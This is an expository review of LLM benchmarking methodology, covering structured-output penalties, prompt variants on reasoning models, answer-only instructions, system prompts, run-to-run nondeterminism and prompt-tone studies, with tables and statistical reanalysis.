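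The difficulty of the benchmark explains more of the difference in results. All three studies tested Qwen3-8B. On GSM8K, enforcing JSON lowered its score little or not at all in the two studies that used it. On the harder MATH-500, requesting JSON lowered its score by 9.1 points, and enforcing JSON lowered it by 15.6.

Llama 3.1 8B's 25-point loss has not been explained, but it may have occurred because Llama, when merely asked for JSON, wrote its working before the JSON, which enforcement prevents. Nguyen and colleagues observed this habit in their own models' replies. Losing that working would matter most if the enforced schema had no reasoning field, but the book's chapter on the experiment doesn't list the fields. The same book provides some indirect support for this explanation. Enforcing a schema for Llama's function calls, which were already valid, changed their accuracy by 0.0 points,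 and choosing a function needs less working than solving a word problem. An evaluator could test the explanation by counting how many of Llama's unenforced replies contain text before the JSON.

Training may also matter. Schall and de Melo, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, compared 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models but often hurt instruction-tuned models on generation tasks. All the models in the three ablations were instruction-tuned or similar, so this difference cannot explain why the studies disagree, but it is another reason to expect the effect to vary between models.

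### Why Haiku 4.5 lost nothing in one study and 36 points in another

Lee and colleagues found that requesting JSON raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score on MATH-500 by 1.1 points, while Fan found that it lowered the same model's score on MATH-Hard by 36.2 points.

| | Lee and colleagues | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500, of mixed difficulty | 100, all from the hardest level |
| JSON form | reasoning and answer | more than a dozen kinds of entry |
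| Token limit | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Free text | 91.8% | 88.7% |
| JSON requested | 92.9% | 52.5% |

In Fan's tests, the large loss occurred only when the problems were hard enough to need long solutions, the form made those solutions longer, and the token limit cut them off. With a short form like Lee and colleagues', Haiku lost nothing even on the hardest problems with a limit of 2,048 tokens. The long form did no harm on easy problems, and on hard ones it lowered the score by at most about 5 points when the limit was 8,192.

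Fan also classified 35 problems that Haiku had solved in free text but not in the long form. In 20 of them, the main error was missing reasoning, which Fan interprets as the model stopping early to fill in the fields. The token limit is a simpler explanation, since it had cut off nearly all of Haiku's wrong JSON replies.

The two studies therefore don't conflict about Haiku. A short JSON form with enough space doesn't visibly lower its score, though the long form could still lower it by a few points.

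### Ways to recover the lost accuracy

All the successful remedies let the model reason before it has to follow the format. Lee and colleagues added a description of the format or worked examples to the prompt, but most of the drop in scores remained.

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to reason first and then format its answer in the same reply. Fan's delayed format did this and recovered most of the loss for Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

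A stricter version uses two calls. The model first answers in free text, from a prompt that doesn't mention a format, and then rewrites that answer in the required format. A third option keeps the single prompt and switches on the thinking phase. The table shows Lee and colleagues' results on MATH-500, in points relative to free text with the same thinking setting.

| Model | One pass | Two passes | One pass with thinking |
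|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −7 | +2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −8 | −1 | +1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −5 | +3 | −2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −7 | +1 | 0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | −10 | 0 | −3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −6 | +1 | 0 |

Across all three benchmarks, two passes scored significantly higher than a single pass in 42 of 72 comparisons and lower in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. On GPQA Diamond, four of the six models scored 4 to 8 points higher with two passes than in free text, which is odd because the second pass only reformats the answer. The scoring program may have missed some free-text answers that it could read after reformatting. This is quite likely, since SmolLM3-3B's free-text score on GPQA Diamond was 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

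Two passes use roughly twice as many tokens, and the second can introduce mistakes. A different model can do the second pass, but it can make mistakes too. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) re-examined the replies from Tam and colleagues' 2024 study, where Claude 3 Haiku had extracted the answers. They found that Haiku often missed the first model's answer on the diagnosis task.

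Thinking raised accuracy more, by 9.2 points on average, but significantly lowered it in 11 of the 72 comparisons, eight of them on ZebraLogic. It also lowered OLMo 3 7B's free-text score on ZebraLogic from 69.3% to 51.7%, perhaps because long thinking used up the token limit. Thinking did not repair the loss in writing quality, whereas two passes repaired most of it.

Thinking protected reasoning scores, apparently because the models solved the problem much as they would have in free text and dealt with the format afterwards. The length of the thinking phase depended mainly on the question, and fewer than 3% of its sentences mentioned formatting. Without thinking, 71% of structured replies were shorter than the free-text reply to the same question, and answers changed from right to wrong most often where the length changed most.

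The last remedy combines free reasoning and enforcement in one reply. *Thinking Before Constraining* lets the model write freely until a trigger token appears. The software then applies the mask until the JSON object is complete. This adds only 10 to 20 tokens to a reply. An earlier method, CRANE, applies the mask only between two special symbols, but it needs carefully written examples in the prompt.

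An opening brace is a poor trigger for the mask on mathematics problems because small models sometimes write one in the middle of a calculation, which forces them to answer too soon. With that kind of trigger, Qwen3-8B scored between 76% and 79% on GSM8K without worked examples. In the later *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen and colleagues triggered the mask only when the model was about to end its reply, and the same model scored 91.4%, though the prompts and schemas also differed. The software must also limit the length of the unconstrained part in case the model never stops.

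With the safer trigger, this method scored 0.4 to 2.8 points higher than two passes for all nine models tested on GSM8K. The comparison comes from the group that developed the method, and the margins are small. The method's main advantage is that it needs only one call to reach about the same accuracy as two passes.

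## No system prompt, an expert role or the answer letter only: a test on eight reasoning models

A model that has worked out its answer in a thinking phase loses little accuracy when it must then write JSON. Telling it to reply with a single letter should be just as harmless. Ku's LSAT study of April 2026 tested this on eight reasoning models: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking, QwQ-32B and two small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. Newer models have since replaced all eight.

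Every model answered every question under three conditions: no system prompt, the expert-persona prompt and the letter-only prompt. For logical reasoning, the expert prompt's method was to find the conclusion and premises, name the pattern of reasoning, find the gap or flaw, give a specific reason against each wrong option, and check the choice against the question.

The 77 questions of the April 2025 test came out after every model's training data ended, so no model could have memorised them. The other 1,037 questions came from ten older tests, which the models may have seen in training. There is little sign that this helped them, since seven of the eight models had scores on the newer and older questions that differed by no more than 3 percentage points. On the 77 newer questions, Kimi K2 Thinking made no mistakes without a system prompt, and DeepSeek-R1 made none with either the expert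 role or the instruction to give only the answer letter.

### Accuracy on the 1,037 older questions

Ku compared the three prompts with Cochran's Q. With three prompts, the formula reduces to

Q = 3 × Σ_j (C_j − C̄)² / m

Here C_j is the number of correct answers under prompt j, C̄ is the average of C_j over the three prompts, and m is the number of questions the model got right under some prompts and wrong under others. Q is large when the C_j values differ a lot but m is small. The values of m below follow from the published accuracies and Q.

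| Model | No system prompt | Expert prompt | Letter only | Q | p-value | Questions with mixed results | Pairs of prompts shown to be equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.93 | 63% | 15 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.22 | 90% | 27 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 3.56 | 17% | 27 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.9% | 0.36 | 83% | 22 | 3 of 3 |
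| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.0% | 1.28 | 53% | 61 | 3 of 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 0.07 | 97% | 89 | 2 of 3 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% | 0.79 | 67% | about 400 | 0 of 3 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% | 0.96 | 62% | about 365 | 0 of 3 |

The prompt made no significant difference to any model's overall accuracy. Averaged over the six larger models, accuracy was 0.2 points lower with the expert prompt than with no system prompt, and 0.1 points lower with the letter-only prompt.

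The last column uses Ku's margin of 2 points and covers all the questions together. Ku also ran the equivalence test on each type of question separately, which makes nine comparisons per model. The number each model passed differs between the paper's summary and its detailed results. Gemini, for example, passed eight according to the summary and five according to the detailed results.

### A false alarm on 77 questions

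On the newer test, the prompt had a significant effect on one model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama. It got 41 questions right with no system prompt (53.2%), 46 with the expert prompt (59.7%) and 54 with the letter-only prompt (70.1%). The average is 47, so the squared differences are 36, 1 and 49, and 28 questions had mixed results:

Q = 3 × 86 / 28 = 9.21, which gives a p-value of 1.0%

The 17-point gain from a one-line instruction was probably chance. If the prompts have no effect and eight models are each tested at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. The probability of at least one p-value as low as 1% is about 8%, so this calculation alone can't establish whether the gain was chance.

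The larger set is more convincing. The same model's three scores on it were within 1.5 points of each other, and the letter-only prompt was not the best. In reading comprehension, the expert prompt raised the model's score from 66.7% to 85.2% on the small test but lowered it from 72.8% to 68.3% on the large one.

The model's reasoning on the playing-card question suggests why its answers are so unstable. It alternated between D and E, both wrong, and chose D after writing that it had "spent too much time on this". With the two options so nearly tied, almost any change could switch its answer.

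### Gemini 2.5 Pro in logical reasoning

Gemini's overall accuracy didn't change significantly, but its accuracy on the 633 logical reasoning questions did (the p-value is 0.9%). It made 6 errors with no system prompt (99.1% accuracy), 16 with the expert prompt (97.5%) and 12 with the letter-only prompt (98.1%).

This could also be due to chance. Eight models and two types of question make 16 comparisons, and even if the prompt had no effect, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.9% or less would be about 13%. On the newer test, Gemini scored 94% in logical reasoning both with the expert prompt and without it.

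Still, the larger models tended to do slightly worse in logical reasoning with the expert prompt. Kimi K2 Thinking also had its lowest score with that prompt, falling from 97.8% to 95.9% (p = 4.6%). Of the six larger models, only DeepSeek-R1 improved, and the average loss was 0.7 points. In reading comprehension, scores rose by an average of 0.4 points with the expert prompt. A prescribed method may slightly interfere with a model that already solves logic questions well, but the effect, if it exists, is tiny.

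### Why "letter only" does not stop a reasoning model from reasoning

The letter-only instruction does not affect the thinking phase. DeepSeek-R1's thinking on the playing-card question is about 5,200 characters long, and in it the model checks all five options before choosing A. The explanation that follows mostly repeats the same points, so the model can omit it without losing anything it needed to find the answer.

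Turning off the thinking phase is a better test of whether reasoning matters. This was possible only with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and both were less accurate on the 1,037 questions with thinking off.

| Model | Thinking on | Thinking off | Right only with thinking | Right only without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 95.5% | 38 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 95.4% | 33 | 7 |

Both differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001). Although the drops are small relative to a score of 98%, GPT-5's errors rose from 12 to 47 and Claude's from 22 to 48. Claude lost 3.9 points in logical reasoning but only 0.2 in reading comprehension, while GPT-5 lost 3.8 and 2.7. On the 77 newer questions, GPT-5 fell from 98.7% to 93.5% and Claude from 98.7% to 90.9%, although with so few questions only Claude's loss was significant.

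These losses probably understate the value of written reasoning. The comparison used the baseline condition of no system prompt, which leaves a model free to write out its working in the reply even with thinking off. Ku did not combine thinking off with the letter-only prompt, so the study does not show how these models would score with no written steps at all.

### Shuffled options and repeated samples

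Ku also shuffled the answer options and, in a separate experiment, sampled five replies to each question and took the most common answer. Neither changed the larger models' scores much on the 1,037 questions.

| Model | Right only in the original order | Right only in the shuffled order | Same answer in all five samples | Gain from taking the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 2 | 92.8% | 1.7 points |
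| Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 6 | 91.7% | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 3 | 93.7% | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14 | 11 | 94.9% | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 17 | 15 | 92.8% | 1.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 32 | 32 | 88.9% | 0.4 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 150 | 158 | 35.3% | 3.9 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 130 | 129 | 44.6% | 4.9 |

For every model, the questions it got right in only one order were split almost evenly between the two orders, so there is no sign that any model favoured particular positions. The small models' results changed on 25% to 30% of the questions.

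Ku concludes that the larger models' errors are deterministic, meaning that a model that gets a question wrong gives the same wrong answer every time. The data only partly support this. GPT-5's first answer was wrong on 28 questions, but the most common of its five answers was right on 18 of them. Across the six larger models, the most common answer was right in 79 of the 199 cases where the first answer was wrong.

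GPT-5's results are also hard to reconcile. Its first samples scored 97.3%, but it scored 98.8% with the same prompt in the main experiment. That gap is larger than any difference between the three prompts. Its five samples also disagreed on about 75 questions, while shuffling the options changed the result on only five questions. The five-sample experiment may have used different settings, or some replies may have failed.

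### Limits of the LSAT result

GPT-5 was so close to the maximum score that it could not have gained 2 points, so its equivalence test could never have failed for that reason. A 2-point fall would have nearly tripled its errors, from 12 to about 33. An evaluator who cares about rare errors would therefore need a margin narrower than 2 points.

The two small models' scores could have risen or fallen substantially, but their answers varied too much for a precise comparison. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 1.4 points lower with the expert prompt than with no system prompt. In each comparison, about 240 questions were answered correctly under only one of the two conditions, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 1.5. The study therefore found no effect on small models but did not rule out one large enough to matter.

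The expert prompt combines a role, a method, an instruction to think step by step and a fixed form for the final answer, so a benefit from one part could hide harm from another. Experiments that vary only the role mostly find little effect on accuracy, and there is some evidence about the other parts.

- Asking for more thought seems to do little. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested several reasoning models with a prompt that demanded maximum effort. They wrote 10% to 15% more tokens on average, with similar or slightly better accuracy.
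- More detailed instructions can do harm. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 applied a set of rules to 68 spacecraft scenarios. With a generic prompt, it made 7 errors, all of them false negatives. An "enhanced" prompt reduced the false negatives to 4 but added about 20 false positives.

No one seems to have repeated Ku's three conditions exactly on a harder test or with models from late 2026. The closest is Kassis's experiment with professional profiles, where Gemini 3.8 Flash had plenty of room to improve on Humanity's Last Exam but gained nothing from the matched profile. That experiment differs from Ku's because its minimal prompt was still a system prompt and no condition required only the answer letter.

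### Forbidding written reasoning in other models

An answer-only instruction should matter more for models without an active thinking phase, provided they follow it, but many don't. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared asking for a direct answer with forcing one. They forced it by writing the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopping the model after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room for written reasoning.

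One study tested 29 open models of up to 35 billion parameters, with any built-in reasoning mode turned off. When asked to give only the final answer, with no working, the models still wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of the questions in both GSM8K and MATH-500, and on 32% in BIG-bench Hard. Some of these longer replies only restated the question, but on the two mathematics tests about two thirds of them contained a real step of reasoning.

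The extra text made a large difference to accuracy. When a model wrote a long reply to a MATH-500 question despite the instruction, it was right 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, its forced answers were right 17.7% of the time, and its answers when told to think step by step were right 46.9% of the time. When it kept its reply short, the requested and forced answers scored about the same, at 24.3% and 27.9%.

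Ariel and colleagues also ran the experiment on Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500, telling the model to think step by step raised its accuracy by 2.7 points compared with asking for a direct answer, and by 16.0 points compared with forcing one. When asked for a direct answer, the model still wrote long replies to 79% of the questions, so an evaluator who relied on that request alone would wrongly conclude that it hardly needs to write out its reasoning.

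Stronger wording only partly stops models from writing out their working. With no instruction about working, nearly every reply on GSM8K was long. When the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", a third were still long. When answers were forced, by starting the reply for the model and cutting it short, accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% whatever the wording. This makes forcing a steadier baseline, though it can itself change some models' answers.

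Evaluators can no longer repeat Ku's test of switching thinking off on many of the newest models. According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of three leading developers reject requests to switch reasoning off. Telling a model to answer with only a letter doesn't reliably stop it from reasoning. In Bayram's *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra answered 12,000 exam questions at a low reasoning setting, with an instruction to give one letter and no explanation. It still reported reasoning on 46.1% of them, and reasoning made up about three quarters of all its output tokens.

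GPT-6 Astra was right 64.1% of the time when it reasoned and 96.2% when it didn't. The model chose when to reason, probably on the harder questions, so the gap isn't evidence that reasoning hurt. Gemma 4 31B, with thinking off, produced about one token per question under the same "letter only" prompt. Comparing the two models under this prompt therefore partly means comparing a model that sometimes reasons with one that doesn't.

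A strong model can lose many points when it actually answers without reasoning first. *WearableQA* (2026), a test of reasoning about data from wearable health devices, compared direct answers with chain-of-thought. Writing out its reasoning gained Claude Opus 4.6 up to 27 points on questions about a single signal, such as heart rate, and up to 14 points on questions that combined several. Open models gained 2 to 3 points on average.

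Reasoning doesn't help on every test. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), models did significantly better with reasoning off on a multiple-choice text version of a visual pattern test. The paper suggests that the wrong options misled the models during long reasoning. Results were mixed when the models had to produce the answer themselves or work from images. Bayram compared thinking on and off in ten small and mid-sized models, using 100 questions each. Seven scored higher with thinking and three lower, but no difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. In three of the models, between 48 and 80 of the replies with thinking ran out of tokens before giving an answer.

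An answer-only instruction can also make a correct answer impossible. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found this in their own set-up for bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles. Their system prompt required a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had a two-step route, such as "west north", as their answer. Of the 53 models in the study, 47 got all 52 wrong.

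### Removing the system prompt

Ku's results suggest that reasoning models do well on multiple-choice questions without a system prompt. An experiment by Desai and colleagues seems at first to contradict this. They asked Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, to classify online comments as toxic or not. Nearly all of its replies were unusable when it had neither a system prompt nor solved examples, but with a system prompt nearly all were usable.

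But the system prompt was an instruction to respond only with "True" or "False", the format that the scoring program needed. Removing it caused a parsing failure, which doesn't show whether the model could judge the comments. Replacing the system prompt with solved examples made more replies usable, but half the examples were "True", and the model's share of "True" answers moved towards half. Only 10.8% of the real comments were "True".

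*One Battle After Another* (2025) tested how well models follow instructions over many turns, with and without a system prompt that explained the task. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell the most, while Llama 4's improved by about 2%. The comparison used only 50 samples and did not measure reasoning. Here too, removing the system prompt also removed information about the task, whereas in Ku's test the user message contained everything the model needed.

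"No system prompt" can describe different inputs for different models. Qwen2.5, for example, has a default system prompt that may still be sent when an evaluator leaves the system prompt out. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 recommend an empty system prompt, according to *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), so "no system prompt" was the recommended setting for DeepSeek-R1 in Ku's study.

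A system prompt can change what happens inside a model without changing its score. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared the hidden states of 17 older open models with and without various system prompts. It counted a layer as changed if the similarity fell below 0.95, where 1 means identical structure. In the 14 smaller models, minimal system prompts changed about 5% of the layers, formatting instructions 45% and personas 50%. In Qwen2.5-72B, personas changed a third of the layers, yet none of Zheng and colleagues' one-line roles significantly changed that model's accuracy on MMLU.

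## Repeated runs with the prompt unchanged

A model can get different scores on two runs of the same benchmark with the same prompt, as GPT-5 did in Ku's LSAT study. A difference in score between two prompts is evidence of a prompt effect only if it is larger than this run-to-run variation would produce.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Sampling is one cause of variation between runs. At a temperature above 0, a different random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random draws) usually leads to a different reply. Evaluators can't always turn sampling off. For example, users can't set the temperature of OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models, according to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026).

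Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draws but not the rounding errors. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits its sums differently for batches of different sizes. In the lab's test, 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 produced 80 different replies, which first diverged at token 103.

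Rounding errors, like small changes in wording, matter most when two tokens are almost equally likely. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% on another. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding had a significant effect on token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and almost none on those near 0 or 1.

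Reasoning models are more likely to diverge between runs because their outputs are longer. Even if rounding changed only one token in 10,000, a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens would diverge 63% of the time.

Providers can also change a model or its software without telling users, as Fan suspected with Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that identical open-weight models have performed differently on different services, which may use different prompt templates or store the weights less precisely.

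### The size of the variation

Two studies from 2025 measured how much small models' scores vary between runs. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues changed the random seed. Yuan, Li and colleagues kept the temperature at 0 and used 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The table gives the standard deviation of the score in percentage points.

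| Model | What changed | AIME 2024 (30 questions) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | seed | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | seed | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | hardware and batch size | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | hardware and batch size | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (not a reasoning model) | hardware and batch size | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (not a reasoning model) | hardware and batch size | 1.9 | 0.9 |

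The number of questions explains much of the difference between the two benchmarks. Suppose a model always gets the same result on two thirds of the questions and has a 50% chance of answering each of the others correctly. On a 30-question test, its score would have a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points. On a 500-question test, it would be 1.3 percentage points, because more of the lucky and unlucky answers cancel out.

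The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) reports that models with very high or very low average scores on AIME 2025 varied less from run to run than those in the middle. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports standard deviations over eight runs of less than 5 points on AIME, less than 2 on GPQA and less than 0.5 on its other benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU-Pro.

Averaging several runs helps, but on a 30-question test the average is still imprecise. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) ran one model 128 times on AIME 2024 and split the runs into 16 groups of eight. The group averages had a standard deviation of 2.0 points.

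Researchers have mistaken this kind of variation for progress. Open-RS, a set of small models trained by reinforcement learning, had reportedly gained 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged scores over ten random seeds on AIME 2024, Open-RS1 scored 28.9% and the model it was built from scored 28.7%.

They also attribute differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024 between five computer clusters to hardware, but some of this was probably ordinary variation between seeds. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores differed by up to 6 points. With a standard deviation of 6.3 points per run, the highest and lowest of five ten-run averages would typically differ by 4.6 points even on identical hardware.

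Evaluators can make runs repeatable. In Yuan, Li and colleagues' tests, the variation on AIME nearly vanished when the software calculated with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for a popular inference program, which slows it by about 34%. But a repeatable score is only one of the scores the model could have got. If the evaluator then changes a single comma in the prompt, the model may produce a different chain of thought, and the score may change by chance, as it could with a new seed.

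### GPQA Diamond, 100 times per question

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, from the Wharton School, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured how much results on individual questions varied between runs. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times with each of four prompts, at temperature 0. One prompt specified the format of the answer, one did not, and the other two began with "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question".

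The researchers then counted a question as correct under three standards: 100 right answers out of 100, at least 90, or at least 51. These are GPT-4o's approximate scores:

| Standard | Format specified | No format specified | "Please" | "I order you" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 30% | 22% | 24% | 22% |
| At least 90 | 36% | 30% | 31% | 33% |
| At least 51 | 47% | 46% | 45% | 49% |

GPT-4o was usually but not always right on about a sixth of the questions, even with the format specified, so a temperature of 0 did not make it deterministic. If it had, each column would contain the same number three times.

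The strictest standard is very sensitive to rare errors. A model that answers a question correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of doing so 100 times in a row. A single unreadable reply among the 100 would also fail the question, which may be why specifying the format seemed to help by 8 points under that standard but hardly at all under the majority standard.

Meincke and colleagues also say that GPT-4o's score of 30% under the strictest standard was not significantly better than the 25% expected from random guessing. That comparison understates the model's performance, because 25% is the chance of guessing a single answer correctly, and a random guesser would practically never get the same question right 100 times in a row.

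"Please" and "I order you" gave similar average scores, except that GPT-4o mini did about 6 percentage points better with "Please" under the majority standard. The differences on single questions were much larger. GPT-4o was right 61 points more often with one opening on one question, and 63 points more often with the other opening on another. If the 100 repeats were independent, chance would move such a difference by only about 7 points, so run-to-run variation can't explain the largest differences. Wording does change some answers, but the gains and losses nearly cancel out over the whole test. The researchers also found no sign that removing their system prompt, which called the model "a very intelligent assistant", noticeably changed average performance.

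### Prompts, seeds and answer order in one framework

*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) compared how much models' scores varied across ten prompts, five random seeds at a temperature of 0.7, and several orders of the answer options. The models were open, had 7 to 405 billion parameters, and included Llama 3.1 and Qwen2. AGIEval, one of the three benchmarks, consists of questions from exams for people. The table gives the gap between a model's best and worst scores, from the steadiest model to the least steady.

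| What changed | MMLU-Pro | AGIEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.3 to 15.2 points | 1.5 to 10.6 | 2 to 7.9 |
| Order of options | 4 to 13.5 | 2 to 7.5 (29.2 for one model) | no options |
| Seed | minimal for all but one model | minimal for all but one model | 0.8 to 3.4 |

On MATH, the gaps between prompts were more than twice as large as those between seeds. Part of the difference comes from comparing ten prompts with only five seeds, which widens the expected gap between prompts by about a third. The prompts also differed in more than wording, since only some asked for step-by-step reasoning. The figures for answer order are high partly because the researchers put every correct answer in the same position, first all in A, then all in B, and so on, so a preference for one letter has the largest possible effect on the score.

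Nalbandyan and colleagues left one prompt out of the figures for prompts to avoid exaggerating them. The prompt, which told the model to reply with only a single letter, sharply lowered every model's score on both multiple-choice benchmarks. They call the drop "a curious phenomenon", but none of these were reasoning models, so in theory an instruction that discourages written working should lower their scores.

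Individual answers were much less stable than the scores. When only the seed changed, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro varied by 2.3 points, but the model gave the same answer all five times on just 38% of the questions. On MATH, two replies from the most consistent model agreed 74.6% of the time across seeds and 69.8% across prompts. Much of the disagreement between prompts would therefore probably have occurred with the same prompt. Answers varied more on harder problems, with 85% identical across seeds for the easiest problems and 30% for the hardest.

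### Two questions out of 50

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025), a study from Penn State, suggests that rudeness makes ChatGPT more accurate. Dobariya and Kumar asked GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions, each in five tones, and ran each version ten times. A very polite question might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Average accuracy rose from 80.8% with very polite prompts to 84.8% with very rude ones.

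On a 50-question test, those 4 points are two questions. Dobariya and Kumar reported the gap as highly significant, using a paired t-test across the ten runs:

t = average gap / (s / √10)

Here s is the standard deviation of the gap from run to run. The very polite prompts always scored between 80% and 82% and the very rude ones between 82% and 86%, so s was small, which made t large. If GPT-4o had been deterministic, with 40 right answers in one tone and 42 in the other every time, s would be zero and t infinite, however few questions produced the gap.

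The test supports the claim that the GPT-4o of the time did better on those 50 questions when the prompts were very rude. It provides almost no evidence about other questions, because the ten runs repeated the same 50. A net gain of two questions has a p-value of at least 50% by McNemar's test, which counts questions instead of runs. A single run of these 50 questions would need a net gain of at least six, or 12 percentage points, to reach significance.

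Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two kinds of chance involved. Prediction noise is the variation in a model's answers to the same question. Data noise comes from using one set of questions instead of another equally good set. The variances add up:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

More runs reduce only the prediction noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) similarly argues that whether an evaluator needs more questions, prompt variants or repeats depends on which kind of variation is the problem. When Wang compared pairs of models on MATH-500, prediction noise was typically more than twice as large as data noise, so repeats were very useful. In the tone study, little prediction noise was left, and the evaluators needed more questions.

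### The follow-ups

The result did not hold even for the same 50 questions. In a second paper, *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) ran them on GPT-4o again in February 2026, ten times per tone.

| Tone | 2025 paper | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

The gap between very rude and very polite prompts fell from 4 points to 0.4, and neutral prompts went from the middle to last place. OpenAI may have changed the model, or the two experiments may have used different settings.

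The 2026 paper also tested four models on 570 MMLU questions, adding sycophantic and threatening tones. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, July 2026) reused those questions with new wordings for each tone and a system prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Both experiments had ten runs per tone.

| Model | Gap, first experiment | Best and worst tone | Gap, July paper | Best and worst tone |
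|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1 points | neutral, threatening | 1.2 points | rude, neutral |
| GPT-5-nano | 11.1 | neutral, threatening | 0.8 | very rude, polite |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 | threatening, neutral | 2.5 | neutral, rude |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.5 | polite, sycophantic | 3.0 | neutral, rude |

Some of the effects in the first experiment were real for those prompts. Flash Lite gave effectively identical answers in every run, so the researchers compared its answers question by question, using Cochran's Q and McNemar's test. Sycophantic prompts scored 10.4 points lower than neutral ones (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹). But the large gaps shrank when the models were told to reason in writing, and each model's best tone changed. The wording of the tones also changed, so the reasoning may not be the only cause. An independent study, *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), found that three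 other models generally did better with neutral or very friendly prompts than with very rude ones, though the difference was significant only on some humanities questions.

The July paper also gives the score of every run. With the neutral prompt and a temperature of 0, GPT-4o scored from 86.8% to 89.1%. That 2.3-point range is nearly twice the gap between its scores with the best and worst tones, so an evaluator who ran each tone once could easily have ranked the tones differently.

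In November 2026, *Fortune* covered the 2025 result and the July paper under the headline *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, and noted that GPT-4o was no longer available to most users. The July paper's main finding is that the number of output tokens varied by up to 44.3% between tones. The largest difference was for Flash Lite, which averaged 1,222 tokens with the neutral prompt and 2,195 with the polite one.

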